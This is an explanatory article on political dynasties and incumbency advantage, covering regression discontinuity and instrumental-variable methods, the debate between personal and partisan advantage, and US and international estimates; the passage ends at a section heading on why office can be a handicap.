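# Political Dynasties and Incumbency Advantage: What the Evidence Shows About Their Causes

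## What incumbency advantage and political dynasties are, and how their causes are identified

Incumbency advantage is the increase in a candidate's or party's chance of winning an election that comes from already holding the office. A political dynasty is a family in which a member holds political office after a relative has held it. Political scientists and economists often study the two together to learn whether having power makes a person, or that person's family, more likely to have it later.

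Adelita Grijalva, a recent American example, joined the US House of Representatives in November 2025 after a special election for the Arizona seat that her late father, Raúl Grijalva, had held since 2003 (Axios, *The political dynasties crowding America's next election*, 2025). Two decades of her father's name on the ballot may have won her the seat, but she might have won under any surname, or any Democrat might have won there. Candidates with famous names also lose. Jack Schlossberg, John F. Kennedy's grandson, lost a 2026 race for a New York congressional seat (Bowman, *Shaheen and Sununu keep New Hampshire dynasties alive*, 2026).

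Researchers distinguish three kinds of incumbency advantage. The personal incumbency advantage belongs to the individual officeholder, so the party loses it when that person leaves. The partisan incumbency advantage is what any candidate of the party holding the seat would have. The inherited incumbency advantage is the effect of a person's time in office on a relative's later chance of winning office.

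### How common dynasties are

*Political Dynasties and the Incumbency Advantage in Party-Centered Environments* (Fiva and Smith, 2016) makes the widest comparison, covering 22 democracies. For each country, it calculates the share of lower-chamber members elected between 1995 and 2015 who had a relative who had already won national office. Norway's share was roughly 7%, close to those of the United States and the United Kingdom. Most of the figures are based on checked biographies, but the one for the Philippines is based on matching names, which can miss relatives with different surnames and count unrelated people who share one.

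Bowman's article puts the share of members of the US Congress in 2026 who followed a relative into Congress at roughly 9%. The difference between 7% and 9% matters little, since the count depends on which chamber, offices and relatives are included. Van Coppenolle and Smith (2022), in *Dynasties in Historical Political Economy*, count only families with at least two members in national office, and only the junior member. Hannah Pingree, a congresswoman's daughter who entered Maine's 2026 race for governor, would not be counted even if she won, because a governorship is not a national office. Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Snyder (2009), in *Political Dynasties*, used a broad definition of kin and found that 8.7% of everyone who served in Congress between 1789 and 1996 had a relative who served there before them. About three quarters of the family links in their data were between close relatives, such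 as parents, siblings, spouses, uncles and grandparents.

These shares used to be higher. Van Coppenolle and Smith report that about 15% of the House of Representatives was dynastic in the early decades of American democracy, compared with 6 to 8% more recently. In the British House of Commons, the share fell from more than 30% in the late 1800s to less than 10%. Ireland and Japan are the exceptions among rich democracies, with shares that have stayed fairly high. Even 7% is far more than chance would produce, because a few hundred people drawn at random from a population of millions would almost never include a relative of another legislator.

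### Stronger to begin with, or stronger because of the office

Sitting legislators who run again usually win, but that alone is weak evidence that holding office helped them. They won last time, so they were probably already the stronger candidates in their districts. Their children may also have inherited talent or money that would have carried them into politics anyway. Researchers use the term "selection" for the explanation that officeholders and their families win because they were stronger to begin with.

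The argument is more than a century old. Mosca (1939), in *On the Ruling Class*, a translation of work first published in 1896, held that ruling classes tend to become "hereditary in fact if not in law" through wealth, connections and childhoods spent around public affairs. He was skeptical that rulers are born cleverer. If fitness to rule were inherited, he argued, ruling classes would grow fitter with each generation and would never fall from power, as they in fact do. Michels (1966), in *Oligarchy*, a reprint from a 1911 book on socialist parties and trade unions, emphasized the effects of holding office. He argued that a delegate elected for one particular purpose stayed on, learned things the members had no time to learn and became hard to replace. The delegate eventually treated the post as his property, as "custom becomes a right".

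Michels and Mosca both expected power to persist, but their explanations differ in a way that matters for measurement. Michels described an effect of holding office. Much of what Mosca described, such as family wealth, can exist before anyone in the family has held office, so a modern researcher would classify it as selection, even if nobody in the family has any special ability.

Politicians are certainly a highly selected group. In *Fortunate Sons*, Feigenbaum, Hall and colleagues (2026) traced members of Congress born between 1830 and 1950, and their parents and brothers, through the US census. By 1940, nearly 60% of the members aged 18 to 40 had a college degree, compared with under 5% of similar young men outside Congress. Brothers shared roughly half of members' advantage over the general population in traits such as education and wealth, which points to family background. These findings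 don't rule out an additional effect of holding office, and where a member's father had held office, that effect may account for some of the apparent influence of family background.

Dal Bó and colleagues set out the problem in a small model. Call a person's political power *y* and their political capital *k*, where political capital means anything that helps a person gain office, such as talent, money, contacts or a known name. Then

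y = α + βk + luck

and the successor in the family starts out with capital

k(successor) = δk + γy.

The number δ measures what passes down the family whether or not the first person ever held power, and γ measures what that person's power adds. Power is self-perpetuating if γ is above zero, meaning that holding power causes later power for the holder's family beyond what fixed family traits would produce.

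Nobody can observe *k*. Comparing parents' power with their children's gives a slope of about δ + βγ (a bit less, because some of the parents' power was luck). That slope is positive even when γ is zero, so researchers cannot use a strong correlation between generations to distinguish the two explanations, however many families they study.

The luck term helps solve this problem, because a person can gain power through luck without becoming more talented or richer. If that person's relatives still do better afterwards, γ must be positive. Most causal research on this subject in effect looks for politicians who gained power through luck and compares them with nearly identical ones who didn't.

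### Close elections as a coin toss

Researchers find comparable winners and losers mainly in close elections. A regression discontinuity design compares cases just above and just below a cutoff, which in an election means candidates who barely won and candidates who barely lost. The idea dates from 1960, when two researchers compared students who had just reached the exam score for a scholarship with students who had just missed it. Lee (2005), in *Randomized Experiments from Non-random Selection in U.S. House Elections*, worked out the conditions under which the same logic holds for votes.

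Lee's condition allows candidates to influence their vote as much as they like, through money, experience or hard work. It requires only that some chance remains in the final count and that this chance is smooth, so that a candidate who might finish just above 50% is about as likely to finish just below. Among near-ties, the winner is then as good as random. Hainmueller, in *Estimating the Causal Effect of Incumbency*, suggests imagining different weather on election day as an example of such chance.

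In practice it goes like this. For each candidate the researcher records the vote margin, which in a two-person race is the candidate's share minus the opponent's. A margin above zero means a win and a margin below zero means a loss, so zero is the cutoff. The researcher then records the outcome of interest, for instance whether the candidate wins the next election. Candidates who don't run again count as not winning, because staying in the race is itself one of the things that office may affect. Finally the researcher keeps only the races within some distance of zero and fits one straight line to the losers and another to the winners:

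Y = a + b·Win + c·Margin + d·Win·Margin + error

Here Y is the outcome, and Win is 1 for winners and 0 for losers. *a* is the expected outcome for someone who barely lost. *c* is the slope among losers. Those who came closer to winning were usually stronger, and they also tend to do better next time. Among winners the slope is *c + d*, so the two lines need not be parallel. *b* is the jump between the lines at a margin of zero, which is the effect of winning at the cutoff.

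An example with invented numbers may help. Measure the margin in percentage points, and suppose the fitted values are a = 0.30, b = 0.20, c = 0.02 and d = 0.01. The chances of winning the next election are then:

| Margin in this election (invented data) | Chance of winning the next one |
|---|---|
| Lost by 10 points | 10% |
| Lost by 5 points | 20% |
| Lost by almost nothing | 30% |
| Won by almost nothing | 50% |
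| Won by 5 points | 65% |
| Won by 10 points | 80% |

At the cutoff, the gap between winners and losers is 20 points. Between candidates who won by 5 points and those who lost by 5, it is 45 points. Crediting all 45 to holding office could overstate its effect, because the additional 25 are associated with the difference in votes, which may well reflect a difference in the candidates.

In Norway, parties win seats in proportion to their votes, and there is no fixed 50% line. Fiva and Smith therefore used the same equation but defined the margin as the smallest change in votes that would have moved a seat.

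### What could go wrong with it

The coin-toss assumption can be tested. If near-ties are random, bare winners and bare losers should look alike in everything that was settled before the vote, such as age, education or who held the seat earlier. A jump in any of these at a vote margin of zero suggests that the assumption may not hold.

Caughey and Sekhon (2011) found that bare winners and bare losers differed markedly in US House elections from 1942 to 2008. *On The Validity Of The Regression Discontinuity Design For Estimating Electoral Effects* (Eggers, Folke and colleagues, 2013) reports that from 1946 to 2010, Democrats had won the previous election for the seat in almost 60% of the races they won by less than half a point, but in only 25% of those they lost by less than half a point. If near-ties were decided at random, these percentages should be similar. Some researchers suspected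 fraud, better lawyers in recounts, or campaigns that knew exactly how many more votes they needed.

Eggers and colleagues ran the same check on more than 40,000 close races in 20 settings across ten countries, including state and mayoral races in the United States and House races in other periods. They found the pattern nowhere else. They think the postwar House result may be a fluke, and it rests on only 113 races. That seems reasonable, though the gap is wide enough that estimates based on extremely close postwar House races deserve some caution. This is less of a concern for Dal Bó and colleagues, because they compared House members who barely won or barely lost their first attempt at re-election, so everyone in the comparison was already an incumbent.

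A limit that is harder to overcome is that *b* is an effect at the cutoff. Lee points out that it averages over all candidates, not just the few in exact ties, and gives more weight to those who were more likely to end up in a near-tie. But a politician who was never at risk of losing gets almost no weight. Fiva and Smith note that many founders of dynasties in Norway were party leaders with safe places at the top of the list, and the method provides little evidence about them.

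An estimate also depends on whether the researcher follows the candidate or the party. Lee followed parties and estimated that winning a seat raises a party's chance of holding it at the next election by 40 to 45 percentage points. This figure combines the personal and partisan advantages, and Hainmueller doubts that the design can separate them.

### Instruments, and how to read the results

Researchers often use winning a close race as a stand-in for something else they want to study. Dal Bó and colleagues wanted to measure how a long career in Congress affects relatives' chances, so they compared legislators who narrowly won their first re-election with those who narrowly lost. Some losers run again and return to Congress, so this comparison understates the effect of a long career.

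The remedy is an instrumental variable, a source of near-random variation that changes the suspected cause and affects the outcome only through it. Here the instrument is the result of the close election, the cause is a long career, and the outcome is having a relative in Congress. To estimate the effect of the cause, researchers divide the instrument's effect on the outcome by its effect on the cause. With invented numbers again, suppose every narrow winner has a long career, as do 40% of narrow losers, who return later. Winning then raises the chance of a long career by 60 percentage points. If winning also raises the chance of having a relative in Congress by 3 points, a long career raises that chance by 3 ÷ 0.6, or 5 points.

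An instrument is valid here only if it affects relatives' political prospects solely through the length of the politician's career. Dal Bó and colleagues also tried a second instrument, the re-election rate of other members from the same party, state and year. A bad year for the party can end a career for reasons unrelated to the politician's own qualities. But if the party stays weak in that state for decades, relatives might struggle for that reason too, and some of the measured effect would then not come from career length. This is less of a concern for the close-election instrument.

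Studies in this field report results in percentage points, which are easy to confuse with percent. A percentage point is the difference between two percentages. Among House members who served a single term, 5.8% later had a relative in Congress, and Dal Bó and colleagues estimate that a longer career adds 6.3 percentage points, which raises the chance to about 12%. In percent, that is an increase of more than 100%. Both descriptions are correct, but saying that a longer career doubles the chance of a dynasty makes the effect sound larger than saying that about six more legislators in every hundred later have a relative in Congress.

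Every estimate carries sampling error, which a confidence interval expresses as a range. The usual 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, and is calculated by a procedure that would capture the true value in 95 out of 100 repeated samples. In Norway, Fiva and Smith estimated that narrowly winning a seat changed the chance of a relative later winning one by −1.9 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, which gives an interval of roughly −6 to +2. A narrow win also led to 1.7 more terms in parliament on average, and after allowing for this, they calculated an interval of −3.5 to +1.3 points per extra term. This interval includes zero, so they found no clear effect, but its low upper end makes a large positive effect unlikely. An interval from −20 to +20 would also have shown no clear effect, but only because they had too little data.

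### Four ways office could help

Even a perfect estimate of *b* combines everything that winning changes into a single number. Van Coppenolle and Smith list name recognition, network connections and campaign money among the advantages that members of dynasties have. Agenda control, the power to decide which options others choose between and when, is another such advantage. Michels noticed it in 1911, describing parliamentarians as masters of controlling meetings and timing motions. To separate these mechanisms, researchers have to compare places and rules where the mechanisms would produce different results.

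If name recognition is the main cause, the advantage should be large where voters pick individual candidates and mostly disappear in closed-list elections, where voters choose a party and the party decides the order in which its candidates get seats. If the main cause is networks, relatives should do well even under closed lists, and even when the first family member to run lost, because a losing candidate still gets to know the people who choose the next ones. If it is resources, the advantage should be larger where campaigns are expensive and smaller where challengers can match the incumbent's spending. If it is agenda control, the advantage should depend on the post, so a committee chair should have a larger advantage than an ordinary member and lose that extra advantage on giving up the chair.

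## How much holding office helps the holder win again

Between 1948 and 1998, the party holding a US House seat kept it about 90% of the time. Lee calculates that the winner of a House race typically had an 80% chance of running again and winning, while the runner-up had a 3% chance. Selection explains much of this success, because many districts lean so far toward one party that its candidate would have won anyway.

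### What Lee found in the US House

Lee used House elections from 1946 to 1998, which gave him 6,558 cases where he could follow a district from one election to the next. He left out years ending in 0 or 2 because redistricting makes it hard to match districts across those elections. He tracked only the Democrats, since in a two-party system the Republican results nearly mirror theirs. The table shows how the Democrats did at the next election after winning or losing a seat.

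| Races compared | Vote share after a win | Vote share after a loss | Chance of winning after a win | Chance of winning after a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All races | 69.8% | 34.7% | 90.9% | 9.4% |
| Margin under 5 points | 54.2% | 44.6% | 68.1% | 20.2% |
| Estimate for an exact tie | 53.1% | 45.4% | 61.1% | 25.3% |

Across all races, the Democrats' vote share in the next election was 35 percentage points higher where they had won than where they had lost. At an exact tie, the gap was only 7.7 points. The gap in their chance of winning the next election shrank proportionally less, from 82 points across all races to 36 at a tie. The estimate at a tie was about 38 points when Lee also controlled for the candidates' experience and the district's earlier results.

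Lee also estimated that barely winning raises by about 45 percentage points the chance that the same candidate will run again and win. A large part of this comes from losers not running again, since barely winning also raises the chance of being the party's nominee next time by about 40 points. Lee's summary figure of 40 to 45 points is therefore a little high for the party and about right for the candidate.

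As a check, Lee estimated the "effect" of winning on the party's vote share in the previous election, which a later victory can't have changed. He got −0.2 points (standard error 1.1). State legislators also have an incumbency advantage. Uppal (2008), in *Estimating Incumbency Effects in the US State Legislatures*, studied 45 states between 1968 and 1989 and found that incumbents were about 30 percentage points more likely to win the next election and received 5.3 points more of the vote.

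Political scientists had worked on this problem for decades before Lee. Robert Erikson pointed out in a 1971 article that a member of Congress who keeps winning where his party is weak may simply be a strong candidate (quoted in Hainmueller, Hall and Snyder 2015, *Assessing the External Validity of Election RD Estimates*). One common way around this was to measure the "sophomore surge", the change in a member's vote share between the first win and the first re-election race. Another was to measure the "retirement slump", the share of the vote a party loses when its member steps down. Both compare a district with itself, which removes much of the district's lean toward a party. But a first-time winner probably had some good luck that won't recur, so the surge tends to understate the incumbency advantage. The slump may overstate it, because the retiring member's last win probably included some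 luck too.

Andrew Gelman and Gary King proposed a regression in 1990 that used all the races together:

next vote = a + b·(last vote) + c·P + ψ·I + error

P marks which party holds the seat. I is 1 if a Democratic incumbent is running, −1 if a Republican incumbent is running and 0 if no incumbent is running. The goal is to estimate ψ, the votes a party gains by running its sitting member instead of a new candidate. Caughey and Sekhon (2011) note in *Elections and the Regression Discontinuity Design* that this approach needs stronger assumptions than Lee's. The same straight-line relationship has to hold in the safest and the closest districts, and members' decisions to retire must be unrelated to how their party would otherwise have done.

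### The person or the party

Lee's method needs weaker assumptions partly because it answers a different question. Gelman makes this his main objection in *Estimating the incumbent-party advantage and the incumbency advantage in House elections*. Lee compares districts that a party barely won with districts it barely lost, so he measures how much a party gains from having won the seat last time. Gelman and King wanted to know how much a party gains from having its sitting member on the ballot.

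Lee's method can show an advantage even when being the incumbent doesn't help the person win. This would happen if voters like to stay with whichever party they chose last time but don't care whether its candidate is the sitting member or a newcomer. In *Regression discontinuity designs*, Gelman imagines a more extreme case, a law that limits every member of Congress to a single two-year term. No incumbent would ever run for re-election, so there would be no personal incumbency advantage to measure, yet Lee's method would work as well as before.

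Lee doesn't dispute the distinction. He calls his quantity the incumbent party advantage and explains in an appendix that it could be zero while the older measures were large, or the other way round. The disagreement is mostly about which quantity should be called "incumbency advantage", and Gelman allows that Lee's makes more sense in India, where incumbency belongs more to the party than to the legislator. But Gelman is right if the question is whether office helps the person who holds it, and Lee's estimate needs a further step to measure that.

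### Why the gap between winners and losers counts the advantage twice

Erikson and Titiunik (2015), in *Using Regression Discontinuity to Uncover the Personal Incumbency Advantage*, found a way to estimate the personal advantage from close races. The problem they noticed is that when a party barely loses a seat, the other party gets an incumbent, who then has the advantage at the next election. The gap between barely winning and barely losing therefore includes both parties' gains added together.

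They write the Democratic share of the vote at the next election as

V = Par + θ·I + (D − R) + error

Par is the vote share an average Democrat would get against an average Republican in that district and year, with no incumbent running. θ is the direct benefit of being the incumbent, such as from being better known or helping constituents. I is 1 if the incumbent is a Democrat and −1 if a Republican. D and R measure how much better each party's candidate is than its average candidate for an open seat.

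The next step depends on several assumptions:

- The first election was for an open seat. Two newcomers who nearly tie should be about equally good on average, which is less likely when one of them is an incumbent who almost lost.
- The winner runs again and is as good a candidate as before, so the winner's quality term stays at zero.
- Some strong opponents decide not to run against the new incumbent (challenger deterrence), which leaves a weaker opponent and gives the incumbent another σ points. For simplicity, σ is the same for both parties.
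- Par changes by the same amount, on average, in the districts each party barely won.
- Voters give no extra support to the party that held the seat, apart from what they give to the incumbent.

The next Democratic vote share is then, on average:

after a narrow Democratic win: Par + θ + σ

after a narrow Republican win: Par − θ − σ

The difference is 2(θ + σ). The personal advantage is θ + σ, since both the direct benefit and the weaker opponent come from holding office. The personal advantage is therefore half the difference.

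Erikson and Titiunik applied this method to 399 House races for open seats between 1968 and 2008, leaving out the South and border states. The gap was 15.1 points, and the personal advantage is half of that, about 7.6 points, with a 95% interval from 4.9 to 11.1. In a district with a Par of 50%, a Democrat who had narrowly won the seat would expect about 57.6% of the vote at the next election, while a Democrat challenging a Republican who had narrowly won it would expect about 42.4%.

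The 7.6 points are close to Lee's 7.7 only by coincidence, because Lee's number is a whole gap and the 7.6 is half of one. Halving Lee's number would not make the two comparable either, because most of his races had an incumbent running in the first election. An incumbent who nearly loses is often a weak candidate and may attract a strong challenger next time, which would hide part of the advantage. Lee's data also go back to the 1940s and 1950s, before the large rise in House members' margins that began in the 1960s.

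Most of these assumptions seem reasonable for open seats. For example, few winners retire before the next election; only one who won between 48% and 52% of the vote did not run again. The assumption that voters give nothing extra to the incumbent's party is harder to defend. Erikson and Titiunik acknowledge that if it is wrong, half the gap equals the personal and partisan advantages combined. Close races for open seats alone can't show how much of the 7.6 points comes from each.

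### Using term limits to separate the two

When a term limit takes the incumbent off the ballot, the incumbent's party still holds the seat going into the election. In *Disentangling the Personal and Partisan Incumbency Advantages*, Fowler and Hall (2014) used term limits together with close elections in US state legislatures to separate the incumbent's advantage from the party's.

The logic is easiest to see with one narrowly re-elected member. Call the personal advantage *p* and the partisan advantage *q*. If the member can run again, the party expects its usual vote plus *p + q*. If the term limit forces the member out, the party expects its usual vote plus *q* only. Had the member narrowly lost, the other party would have a new incumbent who could run again, and the expected result would be the usual vote minus *p* and *q*. The gap between narrowly winning and narrowly losing is then

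no term limit in the way: 2p + 2q

term limit forces the member out: p + 2q

Subtracting the second gap from the first gives the personal advantage, *p*. Hypothetical gaps of 15 and 8 points, for example, would mean a personal advantage of 7 points and a partisan advantage of half a point. The comparison is fair if members about to reach their term limit, and their districts, are otherwise similar to other members and districts.

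Fowler and Hall found a large personal advantage, perhaps larger than earlier researchers had thought. They couldn't distinguish the partisan advantage from zero, and it may even be negative.

Lopes da Fonseca (2017), in *Identifying the Source of Incumbency Advantage through a Constitutional Reform*, ran a similar test in Portugal, using the introduction of term limits for mayors and data from six local elections in 278 municipalities. The limits barred some mayors from running again while their parties still held the office. Her method compares the gap between narrow winners and narrow losers with and without the limit, which removes the effect of anything that influences both cases equally. The advantage was personal in Portugal too, according to Poliscidata's *New Method Reveals Incumbency Advantage Hinges on Personal Effect, Not Party*.

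These results make Gelman's objection less damaging in practice than in principle. If the partisan advantage is close to zero, a party that wins a seat gains almost entirely from the advantage of its new incumbent. This may not be true in the US House, which has no term limits to test it with, or in countries where voters pay more attention to parties. But it would be surprising if party labels helped successors a great deal in Congress and hardly at all in state legislatures with the same two parties.

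### Are close House races really decided by chance?

Lee's estimate comes from the postwar US House, the only place where researchers have found strong evidence that the winners of very close elections aren't effectively random.

Caughey and Sekhon looked at 85 House races between 1942 and 2008 that were decided by less than half a percentage point. The party that already held the seat won 59 of them. In almost 80% of the races, one candidate had clearly more political experience, and that candidate won 70% of the time. *Congressional Quarterly*, which rates races before election day, had favored one party in 44 very close races and picked the right winner in 31, compared with about 22 expected by chance.

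The differences between winners and losers also grew as the margin narrowed, when they should have shrunk. In races within 2 points, Democrats had previously held 50% of the seats they won and 38% of the seats they lost. Within half a point, that gap was more than three times as wide. Lee's checks missed this because he fitted one smooth curve to all the winners and another to all the losers, and the few dozen races next to the cutoff had little influence on either curve.

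To find out whether fraud or recounts could be responsible, Caughey and Sekhon drew a random sample of 75 races with margins under three quarters of a point and looked up what happened after election day. There were recounts in 35 of them, and only three changed the winner, each time in favor of the sitting member. In the closest race in their data, in Indiana's 8th district in 1984, the state certified the Republican challenger as the winner by 418 votes, but the Democratic majority in the House ordered its own recount and seated the Democratic incumbent, who won that count by 4 votes. Cases like this are too rare to explain 59 wins out of 85, and Caughey and Sekhon found little credible evidence of organized fraud. They think a better explanation is what campaigns do while people are still voting, such as driving supporters to the polls in the rain or asking a judge to keep a polling place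 open late. If the stronger campaigns are better at this, the narrow winners are stronger candidates than the narrow losers, and the true advantage could be a fraction of Lee's estimate or possibly nothing.

Eggers and colleagues, who found no such pattern in their other settings, also re-examined the House races. Caughey and Sekhon had listed more than a dozen differences between narrow winners and losers, including money, experience and ratings. After Eggers and colleagues controlled for which party already held the seat, none of the other differences was statistically significant. Incumbent parties usually run richer and more experienced candidates, so if they win more close races than expected for any reason, including luck, the winners will look richer and more experienced too. The many differences therefore reduce to one, which is that incumbent parties won more close races than expected.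 With fewer than a hundred races, though, the tests could easily have missed moderate differences.

Erikson and Rader (2017), in *Much Ado About Nothing*, made a more direct comparison. Among candidates of the party that already held the seat, they compared the 59 who barely won with the 26 who barely lost. If money or experience had helped some of them win, the winners should have had more of it, but they didn't. The two groups also had similar ratings, districts and earlier results. Erikson and Rader find it hard to believe that anything other than luck separated them, because incumbent parties would have to detect a deficit too small for any poll to measure and then make it up, while opponents of nearly equal strength couldn't do the same.

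They also asked how much it would matter if they were wrong. They estimated the advantage in votes at the next election in three ways:

| Races included | Estimated advantage | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All races within a 7-point window | 7.6 points | 1.0 |
| The same, without those closer than half a point | 7.9 points | 1.2 |
| Only those closer than half a point | 7.3 points | 1.9 |

If unusually strong candidates were winning the closest races, removing those races should lower the estimate. It rises slightly instead.

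Luck is still not a fully satisfying explanation. A jump this large in the incumbent party's record would arise by chance about 4 times in 1,000, according to the test Erikson and Rader use. Eggers and colleagues examined 20 settings, and if these were independent, a jump like that would appear in at least one of them about 8% of the time. But no one has offered a convincing account of how campaigns would produce it.

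The evidence for an incumbency advantage holds up fairly well despite this dispute. Even in Caughey and Sekhon's data, winners and losers around 1.5 points from a tie are quite similar on most measures, and the winning party still does much better at the next election. Spending remained unequal in those races, so some of the difference may reflect stronger candidates. But it no longer seems plausible that the whole advantage is an artifact of a few dozen odd races.

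### Seats that are not close

Even a valid estimate from near-ties describes only a small share of elections. Hainmueller and colleagues found that about 8% of races for statewide office in the United States between 1946 and 2012 had a margin under 2 points, while half had margins of up to about 15 points.

Theory gives little guidance on whether the advantage is larger in competitive districts or safe ones. Members in competitive districts have more reason to work for every vote, which could make their advantage larger. Erikson and Titiunik suspect that winners of very safe seats gain little because they have little incentive to try. But an incumbent in a safe seat may deter every good opponent, which would make the advantage larger there. When Hainmueller and colleagues surveyed 165 political scientists, about 36% expected a larger advantage in less competitive districts, 31% a smaller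 one and 33% about the same.

To find out, they borrowed a method that economists had developed for studying admission to selective schools in Boston. A candidate who won by 12 points can't be compared directly with one who lost by 12, because the places they ran in are too different. But if control variables capture everything about a race that links its margin to the next result, then among races with the same values of those variables, who won is unrelated to how the parties would otherwise do next time. Winners and losers could then be compared even far from a tie.

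Studies that rely on control variables usually cannot test such an assumption, but here the researchers can test part of it. If the controls are adequate, a larger margin should no longer predict a better result next time among winners alone or among losers alone. In the statewide elections, this held for margins of up to 15 points, or races where the winner got up to 57.5% of the two-party vote. The average advantage in this wider group was about the same as at the cutoff.

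Hainmueller and colleagues argue that any remaining flaw in their controls would make the advantage seem to grow in safer places, because the winners there would still be somewhat stronger. They found no growth, so they can be fairly confident that the advantage isn't larger in these races. It could still be somewhat smaller if such a flaw hid the decline. Their method also stops well short of the safest seats. The average margin across all the statewide races was 23 points, and there is still no estimate of comparable quality for a governor who wins by 30.

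### Why most incumbents would win anyway

Fowler (2024) argues in *Term Limits* that an advantage of 7 or 8 points is not the main reason incumbents nearly always win. Drawing on his earlier study of American elections, he attributes 64% of incumbents' success to selection on party, meaning that voters in the district prefer the incumbent's party, 12% to selection on the candidate's other characteristics, and 24% to the benefits of holding office. He concludes that high re-election rates don't prove that incumbents have escaped voters' control, since many keep winning for the same reasons they first won.

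Lee's table allows a rough check of Fowler's 24%. The gap in vote share between districts the Democrats had won and districts they had lost was 35.1 points overall and 7.7 points at an exact tie in the earlier election. The second gap is 22% of the first, close to Fowler's figure, although the two calculations aren't the same. For the chance of winning, the share is much larger, at 44% (36 of 82 points).

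The share is larger because a few points of the vote matter most in a tied district. If a party can count on 50% of the vote without an incumbent, another 7 points will usually decide the election. If it can count on 65%, the same 7 points will only widen its margin of victory. Most House districts are more like the second case. Holding office can therefore add 7 points everywhere and still decide only a minority of elections, so a large causal advantage is compatible with Fowler's argument.

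Fowler is generous in saying that most incumbent success reflects the popularity of the candidates, because the candidate's own qualities account for only 12%. The 64% would go to nearly any nominee of the right party, including a mediocre one. That is still selection and not an effect of office, but we can learn little from it about whether voters are choosing good representatives.

Other studies use models of voter behavior to explain incumbents' success, and their results disagree. In Lee's (2001) *The Electoral Advantage to Incumbency and Voters' Valuation of Politicians' Experience*, an early version of his House study, simulations attributed about two thirds of incumbents' apparent success to the value voters place on experience. *Why Do Incumbent Senators Win*, which models Senate elections since 1914, found that time in office had a small or even negative effect on senators' support,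 although those running for re-election won almost 80% of the time. They also faced weaker opponents than candidates for open seats did. These results depend on each model's assumptions about what voters value, so they deserve less weight than the jump in votes at a tie, which researchers can measure without such assumptions.

Jacobson, in *It's Nothing Personal*, reports that by the mid-2010s the advantage of House incumbents had fallen to levels last seen in the 1950s, as voters became more loyal to their parties. Incumbents now find it much harder to win reelection in districts that favor the other party, and those in districts that favor their own party need the advantage less than ever.

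## Where the advantage of office shrinks or becomes a handicap

### The rise and fall in the United States

The low advantage that Jacobson found in the 2010s came after decades of growth. *The Incumbency Advantage in U.S. Elections* (Ansolabehere and Snyder 2002) traces that growth from 1942 to 2000 across nearly every kind of state and federal office, from governor and senator down to auditor and public utility commissioner. It compares the vote shares of a party's incumbents with those of its other candidates in the same state and year. Incumbency added about 2 percentage points to a candidate's vote share in the 1940s and 1950s, 4 in the 1960s, 6 in the 1970s and 8 by the 1990s.

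Most explanations for the growth in the incumbency advantage relied on features of legislatures, such as redrawn districts, seniority and spending on local projects. None of these applies to a state auditor, yet the advantage of auditors and other minor statewide officials tripled. Governors and senators had an advantage of 9 to 10 points in the 1980s and 1990s, while state legislators had about 5. Ansolabehere and Snyder concluded that the growth probably had a common cause, but they couldn't identify it. They considered weaker party loyalty as a cause, but incumbency didn't matter more for the offices where party mattered less.

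Jacobson's later data make party loyalty a more convincing explanation, because they also cover its recovery. Loyalty in House elections fell 16 points between 1956 and 1980 and was back at its 1956 level of 90% by 2012. In 1956, about 5% of voters supported their own party's presidential candidate but the other party's House incumbent. This share stayed above 14% from 1972 to 1992 and was 6% in 2012. The incumbency advantage rose and fell with it, falling to between 3.0 and 3.7 points in 2014. The connection is fairly direct, since an incumbent can't win over many of the other party's voters if they refuse to cross party lines.

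The change is clearest among members who won in districts that lean toward the other party. In 1974, 29 Democrats took seats from Republicans in Republican-leaning districts, and more than 80% of them were still in office after the 1978 election. Sixteen of the Democrats who did the same in 2008 ran again in 2010, and all of them lost.

### Smaller vote advantages and high re-election rates

The advantage appears to have kept shrinking. In *U.S. House results can be predicted with 98% accuracy*, FairVote, a group that campaigns to change how the House is elected, estimates that incumbents in 2024 did only 1.1 points better than non-incumbents after controlling for other factors. This is the lowest figure it has recorded. FairVote uses its own method, so the drop from Jacobson's 3 points may partly reflect the difference in methods.

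Even so, 96% of the House incumbents who sought re-election in 2024 won, according to FairVote's *81% of House seats are already decided*. Four lost in primaries, and 372 of the remaining 383 won the general election. Brookings (2024) gives the same rate for 1976, when incumbency was worth several times as many votes. The rate could stay high because most members represent districts that their party would win without the extra votes that incumbency brings.

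In the 2026 midterms, 37 House Republicans lost in the general election and 11 House members lost primaries, according to ABC News' *110 House members and 19 senators will not return to their seats* (2026). These counts imply that about 87% of the House members who sought re-election won, close to the 87.7% who won in 1974.

A large enough national swing can defeat incumbents even if their vote advantage stays the same, so this doesn't mean that the advantage fell again. There doesn't yet seem to be an estimate of the advantage in 2026, but the early results suggest that it was small. Republicans had not won any House seats in districts that Trump carried by less than 11 points in 2024, according to a Reuters report quoted in Political Wire's *Few Republican Seats Were Safe* (2026). If incumbency were worth many votes, a few sitting members should have survived in such districts. Bonica (2026),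 in *Parties Are Electable, Not Candidates*, also found that in ten key states the vote for statewide candidates differed from the combined House vote by only 1.3 points on average, which leaves little room for individual candidates' appeal to affect the vote.

### Countries where a narrow win hurts

In some countries, winning an election is estimated to lower a party's chance of winning the next one. Descamps, Marx and colleagues (2026), in *The Global Incumbency Advantage*, collected 94 estimates from 58 studies of close elections in 29 countries. On average, narrowly winning a local office or a seat in parliament raised a party's chance of winning the next election by 14 percentage points in OECD countries, which are mostly rich democracies, and lowered it by 5 points elsewhere.

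India is one of the best-known cases. Leigh Linden's 2004 study compared candidates who narrowly won seats with those who narrowly lost. De Magalhães and Hirvonen (2026), in *Cross-country comparison of the Incumbency Advantage*, use his results to calculate that winning raised a candidate's chance of winning the next election by 15 percentage points in the 1980s and lowered it by 25 points in the 1990s. Their own estimate for 1989 to 2019 is a drop of 8 points. Nearly all of that period comes after the change Linden found, so the 1990s may have been unusually bad for Indian incumbents, though the two estimates could also differ because of the data.

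In Brazil and Zambia, the measured effect of incumbency depends on whether a study follows the party or the politician. Marko Klašnja and Rocío Titiunik compared parties that narrowly won or lost Brazilian mayoral elections and found that winning hurt the party in the next election. Bobbie Macdonald found a similar disadvantage for parties in Zambia's parliamentary elections. But when De Magalhães and Hirvonen followed individual members of Zambia's parliament, they found a large advantage. Studies of individual Brazilian mayors show either an advantage or no clear effect. Both the party and individual results can be correct where politicians often change parties, because a mayor may take the benefits of office to a new party and leave the old one with the blame.

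De Magalhães and Hirvonen applied the same method to individual legislators in 38 countries. Their estimates range from clearly positive, as in the United States and the United Kingdom, to somewhat negative, as in Uganda (−7 points) and The Gambia (−10 points). The exact ranking of countries is unreliable because the most extreme estimates come from small legislatures and are very imprecise.

### Why office can be a handicap

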